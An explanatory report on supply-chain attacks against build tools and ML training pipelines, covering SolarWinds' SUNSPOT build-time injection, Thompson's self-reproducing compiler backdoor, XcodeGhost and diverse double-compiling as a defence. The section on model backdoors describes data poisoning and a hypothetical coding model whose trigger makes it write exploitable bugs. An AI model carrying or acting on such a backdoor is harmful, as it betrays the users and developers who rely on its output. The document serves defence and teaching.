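# Supply-chain attacks on software build tools and machine-learning training pipelines

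## What is a build pipeline, and what does an attacker gain by controlling one?

A software supply-chain attack targets the code, tools or machines that produce a program, and reaches its victims when they install that program. One form targets the build pipeline, the tools and machines that turn source code into a signed, published artifact, such as an installable program, a package, a container image (a program bundled with the files it needs to run) or a file of model weights. An attacker who controls the pipeline can put malicious code into every artifact it produces without changing the source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this problem in a lecture printed in 1984. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) recounts a large attack of this kind that became public in December 2020, in which attackers injected code into SolarWinds' Orion software at build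 time and used it to breach several branches of the US government.

A machine-learning training pipeline is similarly made up of the data, code, software libraries and machines used to train and deploy a model. Machine-learning developers also trust a great deal of software that they did not write and rarely inspect.

### From source code to an installed program

Suppose a small company sells a program that reads a folder of invoices and adds up the totals. Its developers write the source code, the human-readable text of the program, and keep it in a repository, a store that records every change and who made it. Much of the vocabulary for the next steps comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification now at version 1.2. SLSA's *Build* terminology defines source as whatever people directly wrote or reviewed, and this is where the supply chain starts.

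The program has to open PDF files, and the developers don't want to write a PDF reader, so they use somebody else's library. That library is a dependency, an artifact from elsewhere that the build takes in. The PDF library in turn uses a compression library that the developers may never have heard of, which makes it a transitive dependency. At the start of a build, a tool called a dependency manager reads the short list of dependencies that the developers declared and works out the whole tree. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of attacks on open-source supply chains, describes this step. Because dependencies have dependencies of their own, *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) defines an application's supply chain recursively, so that it includes the supply chains of all its dependencies.

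A compiler then translates the source code into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one executable file. Both are programs that somebody else built. Lamb and Zacchiroli count them as build inputs, along with the source and the dependencies, and note that changing any input may legitimately change the output. A new compiler version can therefore produce a different file from the same source even if nobody has done anything wrong.

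Most companies of any size compile their software on a build server rather than a developer's laptop. The server starts work automatically when a developer marks a version for release. Chandramouli, in a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the typical stages of an automated pipeline as build, test, package and deploy. In SLSA's more detailed description, a control plane receives the request, fetches a first set of dependencies, prepares a build environment and starts the build steps inside it, which may fetch further dependencies as they run. The build then produces its artifacts, and on better-secured platforms the control plane also generates provenance, a record of which inputs, tools and steps produced them. A signed statement of this kind, which others can verify, is called an attestation.

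In the last two steps, the company signs the artifact and publishes it in a package registry, which maps a fixed name ("invoice-totaller") to a file that changes with each release. A customer's computer requests the package by name and installs whatever file the registry returns. Hardly anyone repeats the build to check that the file matches the source. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that secure source code is not sufficient, because most users and companies never compile it themselves.

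### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash under a sound modern function. If two hashes match, the files are the same, but they could still be unsafe. The check also depends on where the customer got the hash to compare against. A hash on the same web page as the download gives little protection from an intruder who can edit the page.

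A digital signature ties the hash to a person or organisation. Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues explain the procedure in *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2025). The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. For a file f with hash H(f), the signer computes

s = Sign(private key, H(f)).

A customer who receives a file g computes H(g) and runs

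Verify(public key, H(g), s).

The check succeeds if g is identical to f and fails if they differ at all. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Both assurances depend on the customer having the right public key and the signer having kept the private key secret. Anyone who steals the private key can produce signatures that pass the check.

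Neither assurance covers anything that happened before signing. If a tampered compiler adds a backdoor and the build server then signs the result, the signature is valid and protects the backdoored file against later alteration. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, list the signing of unauthorised or malicious code among the threats to a signing system, along with theft of the key. They recommend review and approval before signing, and an organisation may require two trusted people to agree. These controls help restrict who can request a signature, but a reviewer who reads clean source and approves the release will still approve a bad build unless the review also covers how the build machine made the file.

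Signatures catch a file that someone swaps after signing, but only if people use them, and open-source projects have a poor record of doing so. Schorlemmer and colleagues report historically low numbers of signatures on Docker Hub, the Python Package Index and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Python index eventually dropped support for its older signing scheme after years of little use, whereas Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires signatures and has far more of them.

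### From a dataset to a deployed model

Suppose the company now wants its program to read scanned invoices, which requires a trained model. The dataset is a collection of examples, here scans paired with the correct totals. The training code runs the model on these examples and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the answers are. The gradient measures, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The optimiser is the rule that uses the gradient to calculate new weights. The simplest version multiplies the gradient by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from the weight, so a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.48.

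The training code repeats this cycle many thousands of times and periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as one industry's invoices, to prepare it for a particular job. Export converts the chosen checkpoint into the file format that the deployment software reads. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory and usually time. Serving means running the finished model on a machine that accepts users' inputs and returns the model's answers.

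A training pipeline produces a model, which is stored as a file of numbers. A reviewer can read the instructions a programmer wrote for a conventional program, but a model learns its behaviour from examples. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, concludes that attacks on models may be harder to deal with than attacks on software, because poisoned examples don't necessarily leave an obvious trace in the final system.

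### Backdoors and how they get in

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that serves the attacker and stays inactive in ordinary use. The input or condition that activates it is called the trigger. In the invoice program, a backdoor might accept an undocumented password. In the invoice model, it might misread the total whenever a certain supplier's logo appears on the page. A trigger can also be a general condition instead of a fixed phrase. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding model that writes exploitable bugs only when the surrounding code appears to come from an American organisation.

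Data poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor in a model. The attacker places chosen examples in the training data to change what the model learns. NIST's glossary entry for *backdoor poisoning attack* describes a model that behaves as the adversary chooses when an input follows a particular pattern. The training code can run as its developers intended, because the corruption is in the data.

In a pipeline compromise, an attacker tampers with a step between the declared inputs and the finished artifact, so the source code or dataset may be clean. An investigator with enough time could in principle find poisoned examples by searching a dataset, but after a pipeline compromise the data may contain no evidence of the attack.

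Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoning, whether during initial training or later, above other routes for attacking models. That ranking seems more persuasive for outsiders than for attackers who already have access to a developer's systems. Anyone can post text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it, without breaking in. But in Banerjee and Aarne's own scenario, attackers first steal the credentials of several engineers at an AI company to learn how its data filters work. Intruders with that access might well be able to reach the training code too.

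### Four places of attack

SLSA labels nine groups of threats along the supply chain, and *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) lists 107 distinct attack vectors drawn from 183 scientific papers and other literature. For most purposes, it is enough to divide the chain into source, dependencies, build step and distribution channel.

An attack on the source changes the code in the repository. In SLSA's example, an attacker compromised the self-hosted code server of PHP, a widely used programming language, to add two malicious changes. Reviewers could at least notice such changes, because they look at the code in the repository.

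An attack on a dependency changes something the build brings in from outside. In the event-stream case, which SLSA also cites, the attacker published a malicious version of an innocuous-looking package they controlled, without a matching update to its source code. The developers of the final program had not written the malicious code, and the only change in their own repository would have been, at most, a new version number.

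An attacker who controls the build step can add behaviour to a program without changing its source. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* page describes a hypothetical platform that runs one build after another on the same machine. The first build replaces *make*, a standard tool that runs the steps of a build, with a malicious version. Every later build on that machine then uses the malicious version, including builds by people who have done nothing unusual. A shared build cache, where a platform keeps partly finished results to save time, creates a similar opening if one user's build can write entries that another's will read. SLSA's remedies are a clean machine for every build and isolated caches.

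An attack on the distribution channel replaces the artifact after the build. Attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which customers of Codecov, a code-testing service, downloaded its software. (SLSA files this case under publication and treats the channel as the next link, a finer distinction than the fourfold division needs.)

How an attack is classified depends on the victim. If an attacker takes over a library's build server, the library's developers have suffered an attack on the build step, and everyone who uses the library has suffered an attack on a dependency. The backdoor in xz, a compression tool, is also hard to classify because it involves both the supplied files and the build step. According to *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026), the payload sat in files that accompany the build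 and became active through the machinery that produces releases.

### The gain in reach

Suppose the invoice company grows until it sells four programs, each with 5,000 customers and a new release every month. No customer buys more than one program, every customer installs every release, and one server builds all four programs. Suppose also that an attacker makes a single change in January and nobody removes it before the end of the year. These figures are invented.

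| Where the attacker makes the change | Releases affected | Customers reached | Where the change could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One published file in the distribution channel | 1 | 5,000 | The signature check fails |
| The source of one program | 12 | 5,000 | In the repository |
| A library that two programs use | 24 | 10,000, plus other companies' customers | In the library's source or package |
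| The build server | 48 | 20,000 | In the artifacts and on the server |

The change on the build server produces 240,000 backdoored installations over the year (20,000 customers each installing 12 releases), while the swapped file produces 5,000. All 240,000 carry the company's genuine signature. An attacker who controlled the whole distribution channel for a year could offer just as many files, but customers who check signatures would reject them.

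Suppose that in March a customer notices odd network traffic and the company finds the backdoor in that month's release. It deletes the file, reads through the source, finds nothing wrong and builds the release again. The same server adds the same backdoor and signs the new file, and it will do the same to the April release. The company has to find and repair the server, and even a full reinstallation can fail if the replacement tools were built, directly or indirectly, with a tampered one. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* reports an experiment in which one altered starting binary reproduced its implant in later copies of the same tool, even though the build system compiled them from unmodified source.

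Attacking the build step does not always reach the most users. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* rates the spread of malicious code injected during a build as limited compared with injection into the source, presumably because bad source also affects everyone who compiles the project themselves. A popular library could also reach far more people than the four programs in the example. The build step's advantage, according to the same paper, is that malicious code in a pre-built package is typically harder to detect, especially in compiled languages.

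How much an attacker gains also depends on how many projects share a build platform. SLSA recommends that organisations concentrate their trust in a few platforms, because hardening each one takes a lot of manual work and every additional platform gives attackers another target. This is good advice for a company where every team runs its own neglected server, but it also makes each remaining platform a more valuable target. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a more extreme case, in which a handful of models write most new American code. An attacker who subverts one of these models compromises software across the economy, and after nine months the victims can no longer tell which of their code is safe.

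## How did attackers put a backdoor into signed SolarWinds releases?

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors the computer networks of large organisations. Between March and June 2020, it released versions of Orion containing a backdoor, which the security company FireEye later named SUNBURST. Attackers had installed another program, SUNSPOT, on the build server. It swapped one source file for an altered copy while Orion was compiling, so the backdoor never appeared in the source code repository. According to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, the Biden administration formally attributed the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, on 15 April 2021.

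### From first access to signed updates

In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the intrusion to September 2019, the month of the earliest suspicious activity found by then. KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a security news site, gives the exact day as 4 September. In May 2021, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that the attackers had compromised credentials and had access to the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, which means they got in around January 2019 or earlier. SolarWinds could not establish how they did so, but thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee.

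The attackers used those months for research, reading some employees' email and moving files. SolarWinds could not recover the contents of the files but believes they contained source code for Orion and other products. In SC Media's *Sunspot malware scoured servers for SolarWinds builds that it could weaponize*, Brian Coulson of the security company LogRhythm infers that the malware's makers knew the build process in detail beforehand, because the malware blended into it so well.

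In October 2019, the attackers tried out their method without the backdoor. SolarWinds found that the Orion release it sent customers that month contained changes apparently meant to test whether the attackers could insert code into a build. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reports that the test insertions continued through November. The test code was odd but harmless, and nobody noticed it. The attackers learned that an altered build could be compiled, signed and delivered without detection.

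The recovered copy of SUNSPOT has a build timestamp of 20 February 2020, and SolarWinds dates the first insertion of the real backdoor to the same day. FireEye found that SolarWinds signed one backdoored component on 24 March, and more signed updates containing the backdoor followed that spring. In June the attackers removed their malware from SolarWinds' systems. They probably had the access they wanted by then, and each further build risked discovery. Customers who had already installed an affected version still had the backdoor.

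### How SUNSPOT altered a build

The security company CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds with the investigation, published its analysis of SUNSPOT in January 2021. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program whose developers put a lot of effort into not breaking anything.

A scheduled task started SUNSPOT whenever the build server booted. Once a second, SUNSPOT searched the list of running programs for MSBuild, the Microsoft tool that runs the steps of a build and calls the compiler. SUNSPOT had to swap the file before the compiler read it, so a slower check could have missed that moment and left the release without the backdoor.

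MSBuild can build many different projects, so SUNSPOT next checked the command that had started MSBuild, which includes the location of the project's files. It continued only if the project was Orion. SolarWinds later searched more than 70 of its other products and did not find SUNBURST in any of them.

SUNSPOT then compared hashes to make sure that two files were exactly as expected. It first checked the source file it was going to replace. If that file's hash differed from the one SUNSPOT held, SolarWinds' developers had changed the file since the attackers prepared their version, and the attackers' version might no longer fit the rest of the program. SUNSPOT also checked the hash of its own replacement file, which it stored in encrypted form, in case decryption had failed and corrupted it. It left the build alone unless both hashes matched.

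Because of this precaution, any edit to that one file by a SolarWinds developer, even a corrected comment, would have disabled the attack until the attackers prepared a new replacement. They evidently preferred a release without the backdoor to a failed build. Oliver Tavakoli of the security company Vectra told SC Media that when a build fails, somebody has to find out why. An engineer investigating an unexplained error in a file that nobody had edited might well have found SUNSPOT.

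If the hashes matched, SUNSPOT saved a copy of the original file and replaced it with the altered one. SUNSPOT could have replaced several files, but the recovered sample targeted only one, which belonged to Orion's inventory feature. The altered file contained the backdoor and a few added lines to start it. The attackers had also marked their additions to suppress compiler warnings, since an unfamiliar warning in the build log could have given them away.

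The compiler then translated the altered file. The attackers had not tampered with the compiler, unlike in the attack that Ken Thompson described, where the compiler adds the malicious code. After MSBuild finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup copy. A developer who opened the file after the build would have seen the team's original code.

The attackers also needed a way to switch SUNSPOT off. Killing it in the middle of a swap could have left the source files half changed and caused the kind of build error they were trying to avoid. CrowdStrike found a stop signal, probably meant to prevent this, that made SUNSPOT finish any swap in progress and then exit.

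The attack left an extra program and its scheduled task on the server, along with an encrypted log in which SUNSPOT recorded its errors and the time of each attempt. The altered source file was also on the disk while the build ran. FireEye noticed that the same intruders made temporary replacements inside their victims' networks, where they swapped a legitimate tool for their own, ran it and put the original back. It advised defenders to search their logs for files deleted, recreated and run in quick succession. A similar rule could work on a build server, because source files written by people have little reason to change between when the server fetches them and when the compiler reads them.

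### What the existing checks covered

SolarWinds found that the attackers never modified its source repository, so source review could not have found SUNBURST. Scanning the repository in early 2020 with an automated source analysis tool, like the one SolarWinds listed among its release steps in May 2021, would also have missed the backdoor, because the tool would have scanned the same clean files that human reviewers read.

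The attackers had written valid code and tested their method months earlier, so the build succeeded with no errors or new warnings for the build team to investigate. A successful build means only that the compiler could translate the files it received and that the pieces fitted together.

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) shows that the component with the backdoor carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. The attackers did not need to steal the signing key, because the backdoor was already in the file when SolarWinds signed it. The signature check therefore passed for every customer who ran it.

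Customers could test the update themselves before relying on it, but it looked routine. WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack* quotes release notes that promised "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements", and Orion still worked normally after installation. The backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks, and its later network traffic resembled Orion's own. An administrator who tried the update on a spare machine for a few days would have seen a working product and approved it. A longer trial on a machine without internet access would have had the same result, since the backdoor could not have reached the attackers' servers.

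KrebsOnSecurity (2020) found a SolarWinds support page warning that the company's products might not work properly unless customers exempted the products' folders from antivirus scans. Customers who followed this advice were not scanning the folders that held the backdoor. This may have made little difference at first, because scanners that look for known malware had no description of SUNBURST until FireEye published one in December 2020. After that, the exemption could have hidden the backdoor from scanners able to recognise it.

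An ordinary security tool had the best chance of detecting the attack on the build server. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told SC Media that companies often leave such tools switched off on build servers because they can slow or disrupt the work. He was speaking about the industry in general, and neither CrowdStrike nor SolarWinds has published what was running on SolarWinds' server. But the attackers spent months in the development environment without setting off an alarm that anyone acted on.

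The shipped file contained evidence of the tampering. Analysts can decompile a program of this type, turning it back into something close to its source code. When CrowdStrike compared the decompiled component with the injected source, the two were nearly identical. Comparing the decompiled component with SolarWinds' repository would therefore have revealed a large block of code that was not in the repository. Outsiders could not make this comparison because they did not have the source. SolarWinds could, but the work would have been tedious for a product of Orion's size, and the company had no particular reason to suspect its own build.

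### How many customers the attackers reached and exploited

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported in a joint statement with the FBI and other agencies on 5 January 2021 that the attack had affected about 18,000 customers in the public and private sectors (CISA, 2021). This is the most widely quoted figure. The agencies also said that the attackers had followed up on "a much smaller number", and that investigators had so far identified fewer than ten US government agencies in this group.

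By May 2021, SolarWinds had estimated the smaller group at fewer than 100 customers. It objected to news reports that treated 18,000 as the number of victims, because that figure came from its records of how many customers had downloaded an affected version. Some of them never installed it, and others installed it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. Of the customers whose servers could reach the internet, only a very small share showed any activity involving the attackers' server. SolarWinds based this last finding on a sample of DNS records, which show the lookups that computers make to find the address behind a domain name.

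If both figures are right, the attackers exploited fewer than one in 180 of the customers who downloaded the backdoor. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, and an estimate from a sample could be somewhat off. But the US government's statement and the backdoor's design also suggest that the attackers exploited only a small share of these customers. FireEye found that SUNBURST's first message identified the network it was running on, and that the attackers could use their reply to disable the backdoor permanently. They seem to have chosen their targets from among the 18,000 customers who downloaded it.

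The attackers had good reasons to choose their targets carefully. FireEye reports that the attackers often set up servers dedicated to a single victim, which takes work. Each additional break-in also gave another security team a chance to notice something and expose the whole operation.

The customers they did choose included operators of some of the most sensitive networks in the United States. The attackers read email at the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). KrebsOnSecurity also reported that by January 2021 investigators had found Teardrop, malware that the attackers installed through SUNBURST, at the departments of Energy and Justice and at the office that administers the federal courts. FireEye found other victims in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, including consulting, technology and telecommunications companies.

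### How the attack came to light

FireEye, a SolarWinds customer, discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own company. It disclosed on 8 December 2020 that state-backed attackers had entered its network in search of information about some of its government clients. CRN's *Infected SolarWinds Updates Used To Compromise Multiple Organizations* notes that FireEye had not yet said whether Orion was involved. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and FireEye published its analysis of SUNBURST the next day. FireEye later confirmed to KrebsOnSecurity that the attackers had entered its network through SolarWinds. CISA ordered all federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products immediately.

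By then almost nine months had passed since SolarWinds signed the component that FireEye analysed, and nearly two years since the attackers first had access to SolarWinds. The backdoor was discovered partly because the attackers chose to attack FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins and had the staff to trace one back to a signed update from a trusted supplier. Most of the other customers would have found that much harder.

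One of the earlier signs came from Palo Alto Networks, another security company that used Orion. In the autumn of 2020 it blocked an attempt to load malware on its Orion server, but the public did not learn of the backdoor in Orion until December.

SolarWinds had received two customer reports that it later thought might be related to the attack. It investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but they could not find the cause of the suspicious activity. It also investigated the second, which came in November, and again did not find the backdoor.

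Security specialists disagreed about whether the company should have done better. Brandon Hoffman of Netenrich told SC Media that these investigations should have detected the activity if it was related to SUNBURST, though he said outsiders could not tell how far they had gone. Tavakoli was more forgiving, saying that SolarWinds probably handled hundreds of inquiries during the period and that he wanted to know how many others had also ended without an answer.

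Tavakoli's argument is stronger for the second report than for the first. A support desk can easily fail to connect two cases among hundreds, but in the first case several teams of specialists had investigated suspicious activity involving Orion without explaining it. The obvious checks would have misled them, though, because the source code was clean and the signature was valid. If the investigation took place after June, the attackers had also already removed their malware from SolarWinds' systems. A fresh build from the same source would have lacked the backdoor, but a mismatch proves little unless a company has made its builds reproducible, because untampered builds can also differ in harmless ways.

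SolarWinds has not published the details of either case, and most of what is known about the build server comes from the company and a firm that worked for it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed on American stock markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. A trial might have added to the record, but the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) announced that the agency was dropping the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again.

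After the attack, SolarWinds redesigned its build process. It now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own user credentials, and compares the results. If an attacker planted something like SUNSPOT in one environment, its result wouldn't match the other two, so the attacker would have to break into all three to avoid a mismatch. The comparison is only useful if the environments are independent. If all three used a compiler containing the same malicious code, their results could match even though each had the same backdoor.

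## Can a compiler insert a backdoor that no source code shows?

A compiler can add a backdoor to a program whose source code is clean. It can also insert the code that does this into every new compiler people build with it, so the compiler's own source code can be clean too. Ken Thompson explained how in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983.

The idea was already about ten years old. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces it to Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 study of the security of the Multics operating system. They pointed out that the Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so a trap door in it could survive recompilation. Thompson had read about this in an Air Force document, and he built a working version.

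### Thompson's three stages

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, starts with an exercise from his college days, to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. A program that contained a full copy of its text would need another copy inside that one, and so on forever, so the program instead stores most of its text once, as data, and prints it twice. It first prints the data as a list of character codes, which reproduces the stored copy, and then as ordinary text, which reproduces the instructions. Thompson's later argument relies on the fact that another program can write such a program, and that it can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with everything else.

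The second stage describes a harmless oddity of compilers. Thompson's C compiler was itself written in C, so compiling each new version required an existing C compiler. C programmers write \n for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source can define this symbol in terms of itself, in effect "where the programmer wrote \n, produce \n", because the existing compiler already has the right character code built in.

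Suppose the developers now want \v to stand for a vertical tab, which has the code 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognize \v and rejects source code that uses it. The developers therefore write the number 11 in the compiler's source, compile it, and install the result as the new official compiler. They can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. Every later compiler will still translate \v to 11 because it gets the value from the compiler that built it, although the number no longer appears in the source. Thompson compared this to learning, since the developers have to tell the compiler only once.

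In the third stage, Thompson used the same process to pass on a backdoor. He altered the compiler so that it mistranslated the Unix login program, which then accepted either the user's real password or one Thompson had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have spotted this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the compiled program. He needed the self-reproducing program for this because the inserted code has to include the instructions for inserting it again.

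Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the result and restored the original source. The backdoor remained in the compiler's executable, just as the number 11 had. He noted that an assembler, a program loader or a processor's microcode could hide a backdoor equally well, and that tampering is harder to find at lower levels. AI coding agents that modify their own code are a newer place where a backdoor might persist.

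### Two generations of rebuilding

Wheeler's notation helps show the effect of a rebuild. Let c(s, b) be the executable produced by compiling source code s with compiler b, and let S be the compiler's clean source.

Suppose first that an attacker makes only the login alteration and installs the resulting compiler, B. Administrators later rebuild their compiler from clean source, which gives c(S, B). B interferes only with the login program, so it translates S correctly and the new compiler is clean. Recompiling the login program with the new compiler removes the backdoor, so the attack lasts for only one generation of the compiler.

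Now suppose that the attacker makes both alterations and installs the resulting compiler, B₁. The administrators rebuild from clean source:

B₂ = c(S, B₁).

B₁ recognises S and inserts both alterations, so B₂ contains them although S does not. The administrators are still suspicious and rebuild once more, this time with the compiler they have just made:

B₃ = c(S, B₂).

B₂ also recognises S and inserts both alterations again. B₃ is therefore compromised, like B₁, and so is the login program it compiles. Further rebuilds would give the same result. The administrators might compare B₃ with B₂ to check that the source produces the compiler they are running. The two files match exactly because the tampering copies itself accurately, so the check gives false reassurance.

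The administrators could read the compiler's machine code instead of its source. Wheeler considers this impractical for an industrial compiler, given its size and how often it changes. Thompson also subverted the disassembler, the tool that displays machine code in readable form, in his demonstration, so this inspection could have missed the backdoor.

### What Thompson built

Thompson said in a talk in March 2023 that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, then asked him for a copy. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) publishes the code with a line-by-line explanation and runs it on a simulated Unix system of the period. The attack consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The dates stored with the files show that Thompson had finished it by June 1975, eight years before his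 1983 lecture.

Cox built a clean compiler and a tampered one, then used each of them to compile the clean source.

| Compiler used | Source compiled | Size of the new compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Clean | Altered | 12,918 bytes |
| Tampered | Clean | 12,918 bytes |

The third compiler differed from the second in a few bytes, because the executable records the name of the source file and Cox had named the altered source differently. After another rebuild the copies were identical. Cox then recompiled the login program from clean source and logged in as the system's administrator with Thompson's password.

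Cox was surprised by how little code the attack needed. Thompson's code changes the source text as the compiler reads it, whereas Cox had expected it to work on the compiler's internal representation of a program. Cox also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler, and it too persisted after he restored the clean source and rebuilt. Writing the code is therefore fairly easy, but the attacker still has to get a tampered executable installed where other people will use it, and the tampering has to keep working as the compiler's developers change their source. Wheeler points out that changing the code the attack looks for can disable the attack, though an attacker can guard against this by looking for several things at once.

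Thompson also tried the attack on colleagues by arranging for another Bell Labs group, PWB, to copy the tampered compiler. According to the accounts Cox collected, the group noticed that the compiler grew every time it compiled itself, and eventually broke the self-copying, leaving it with a clean compiler. The growth came from a bug that added one unneeded byte in each generation. Thompson says that the group never found out what was going on. Wheeler wrote in 2009 that nobody had detected the attack. He now says, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, that the group noticed the growth, but that he knows of no evidence that they recognised it as an attack.

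Without the bug, the group would have had much less to notice. The version Cox ran stays the same size from one generation to the next. It is 2,194 bytes (about a fifth) larger than the clean compiler, but only someone with a clean copy for comparison could tell. All the accounts agree that the compiler never spread beyond PWB.

### XcodeGhost

In September 2015, Chinese developers found a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's official toolkit for building iPhone and Mac apps. Researchers at Alibaba named the malware XcodeGhost. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, some developers in China got Xcode from other sources because the installer was nearly 3 gigabytes and could be very slow to download from Apple's servers. About six months before the discovery, somebody had posted links on popular developer forums to copies on a file-sharing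 service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. Palo Alto Networks downloaded these copies and found that every version from 6.1 to 6.4 contained extra files.

One of these files contained compiled malicious code. It sat in a folder where Xcode looks for Apple's standard libraries, so the linker included it in any iPhone app built with that copy of Xcode. The developers' source code stayed clean, whereas SUNSPOT had to change a source file temporarily during a build. Security companies described XcodeGhost as compiler malware, though strictly speaking it interfered with linking, not compilation.

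Estimates of XcodeGhost's reach rose quickly. Palo Alto Networks at first confirmed two infected apps in Apple's App Store. A few days later, the company's *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* put the number at more than 39, including versions of the messaging app WeChat, and said hundreds of millions of users might be affected. By 22 September, Malwarebytes' *XcodeGhost malware infiltrates App Store* (2015) reported that some calculations put the number of apps at nearly 3,500. Wheeler cites a FireEye estimate of more than 4,000. The larger figures are estimates, but they are probably closer to the real total than the first list, which covered only what one company had identified within days.

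The infected apps sent the attackers details such as the app's name and the device's type, language, country and network type. Palo Alto Networks considered this behaviour mild compared with other iPhone malware, and believed this was why the apps had passed Apple's review. It later described remote-control functions that attackers could use for phishing, but Malwarebytes reported that the apps, as released, could not steal passwords. Apple confirmed on 20 September that it was removing infected apps, according to SiliconANGLE's *XcodeGhost malware sneaks into Apple’s App store, infects popular apps* (2015).

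Unlike Thompson's compiler, XcodeGhost did not reproduce itself. It added code to apps, and app developers do not use Xcode to build new copies of Xcode. A developer could remove it by deleting the toolkit, downloading a fresh one from Apple and compiling the app again. It was also easy to detect, because checking the toolkit's digital signature revealed the extra files.

Wheeler describes a virus discovered in 2009, Win32.Induc, that modified installed copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled. The evidence that anyone has used a self-reproducing compiler against real victims is much weaker. Wheeler repeats a story from a programmer, Mike Stute, who recalled that a former graduate student had rigged a compiler to insert messages into a program, add a backdoor to the login program and tamper with new copies of itself. The story closely resembles Thompson's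 attack, but it rests on one person's recollection.

### Diverse double-compiling

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Wheeler argues instead that everybody depends on other people's work, and that Thompson's attack was so serious because nobody had a practical way to check independently whether a compiler matched its source. He developed such a check, which he named diverse double-compiling, from a few sentences that another programmer, Henry Spencer, had posted in 1998.

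Compiling the suspect compiler's source with another compiler and comparing the result with the suspect does not show whether the suspect contains a backdoor. Different compilers generate different machine instructions, so the two executables would differ even if neither compiler had been tampered with. But two untampered compilers should turn the same source into programs that behave the same way. In Wheeler's example, two compilers will almost certainly produce different executables from a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, but both will print 4.

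If the program is itself a compiler, its behaviour consists of producing files, and files are easy to compare. Let A be the suspect compiler, S its source code and T an independent compiler that can translate S. The tester makes two compilations:

X = c(S, T)

Y = c(S, X)

The tester then compares Y with A, bit for bit. (This is the simple case, in which A's developers built it with a compiler made from the same source. If they used a different one, the tester compiles that compiler's source in the first step.)

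Cox's file sizes can serve as an example. Suppose somebody had an independent compiler in 1975 and it turned the clean source into an executable of 15,000 bytes, an invented figure.

| Step | If A is clean | If A is tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Size of A | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| A compiles S | Identical to A | Identical to A |
| T compiles S, giving X | 15,000 bytes | 15,000 bytes |
| X compiles S, giving Y | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
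| Comparison of Y with A | Identical | Different |

When A is clean, X and A are different files because different compilers made them. But both follow the rules in S for turning source code into machine code, so they must produce the same output when they compile S. X produces Y, and A produces another copy of A, so Y and A are identical.

When A has been tampered with, T still compiles S correctly because T does not contain A's alterations. X is therefore clean, and so is Y, because each was built from clean source by a clean compiler. A contains 2,194 bytes that S does not account for, so the comparison fails. The tester needs T because a tampered compiler that rebuilds itself passes the simpler test just as a clean one does, as the second row of the table shows.

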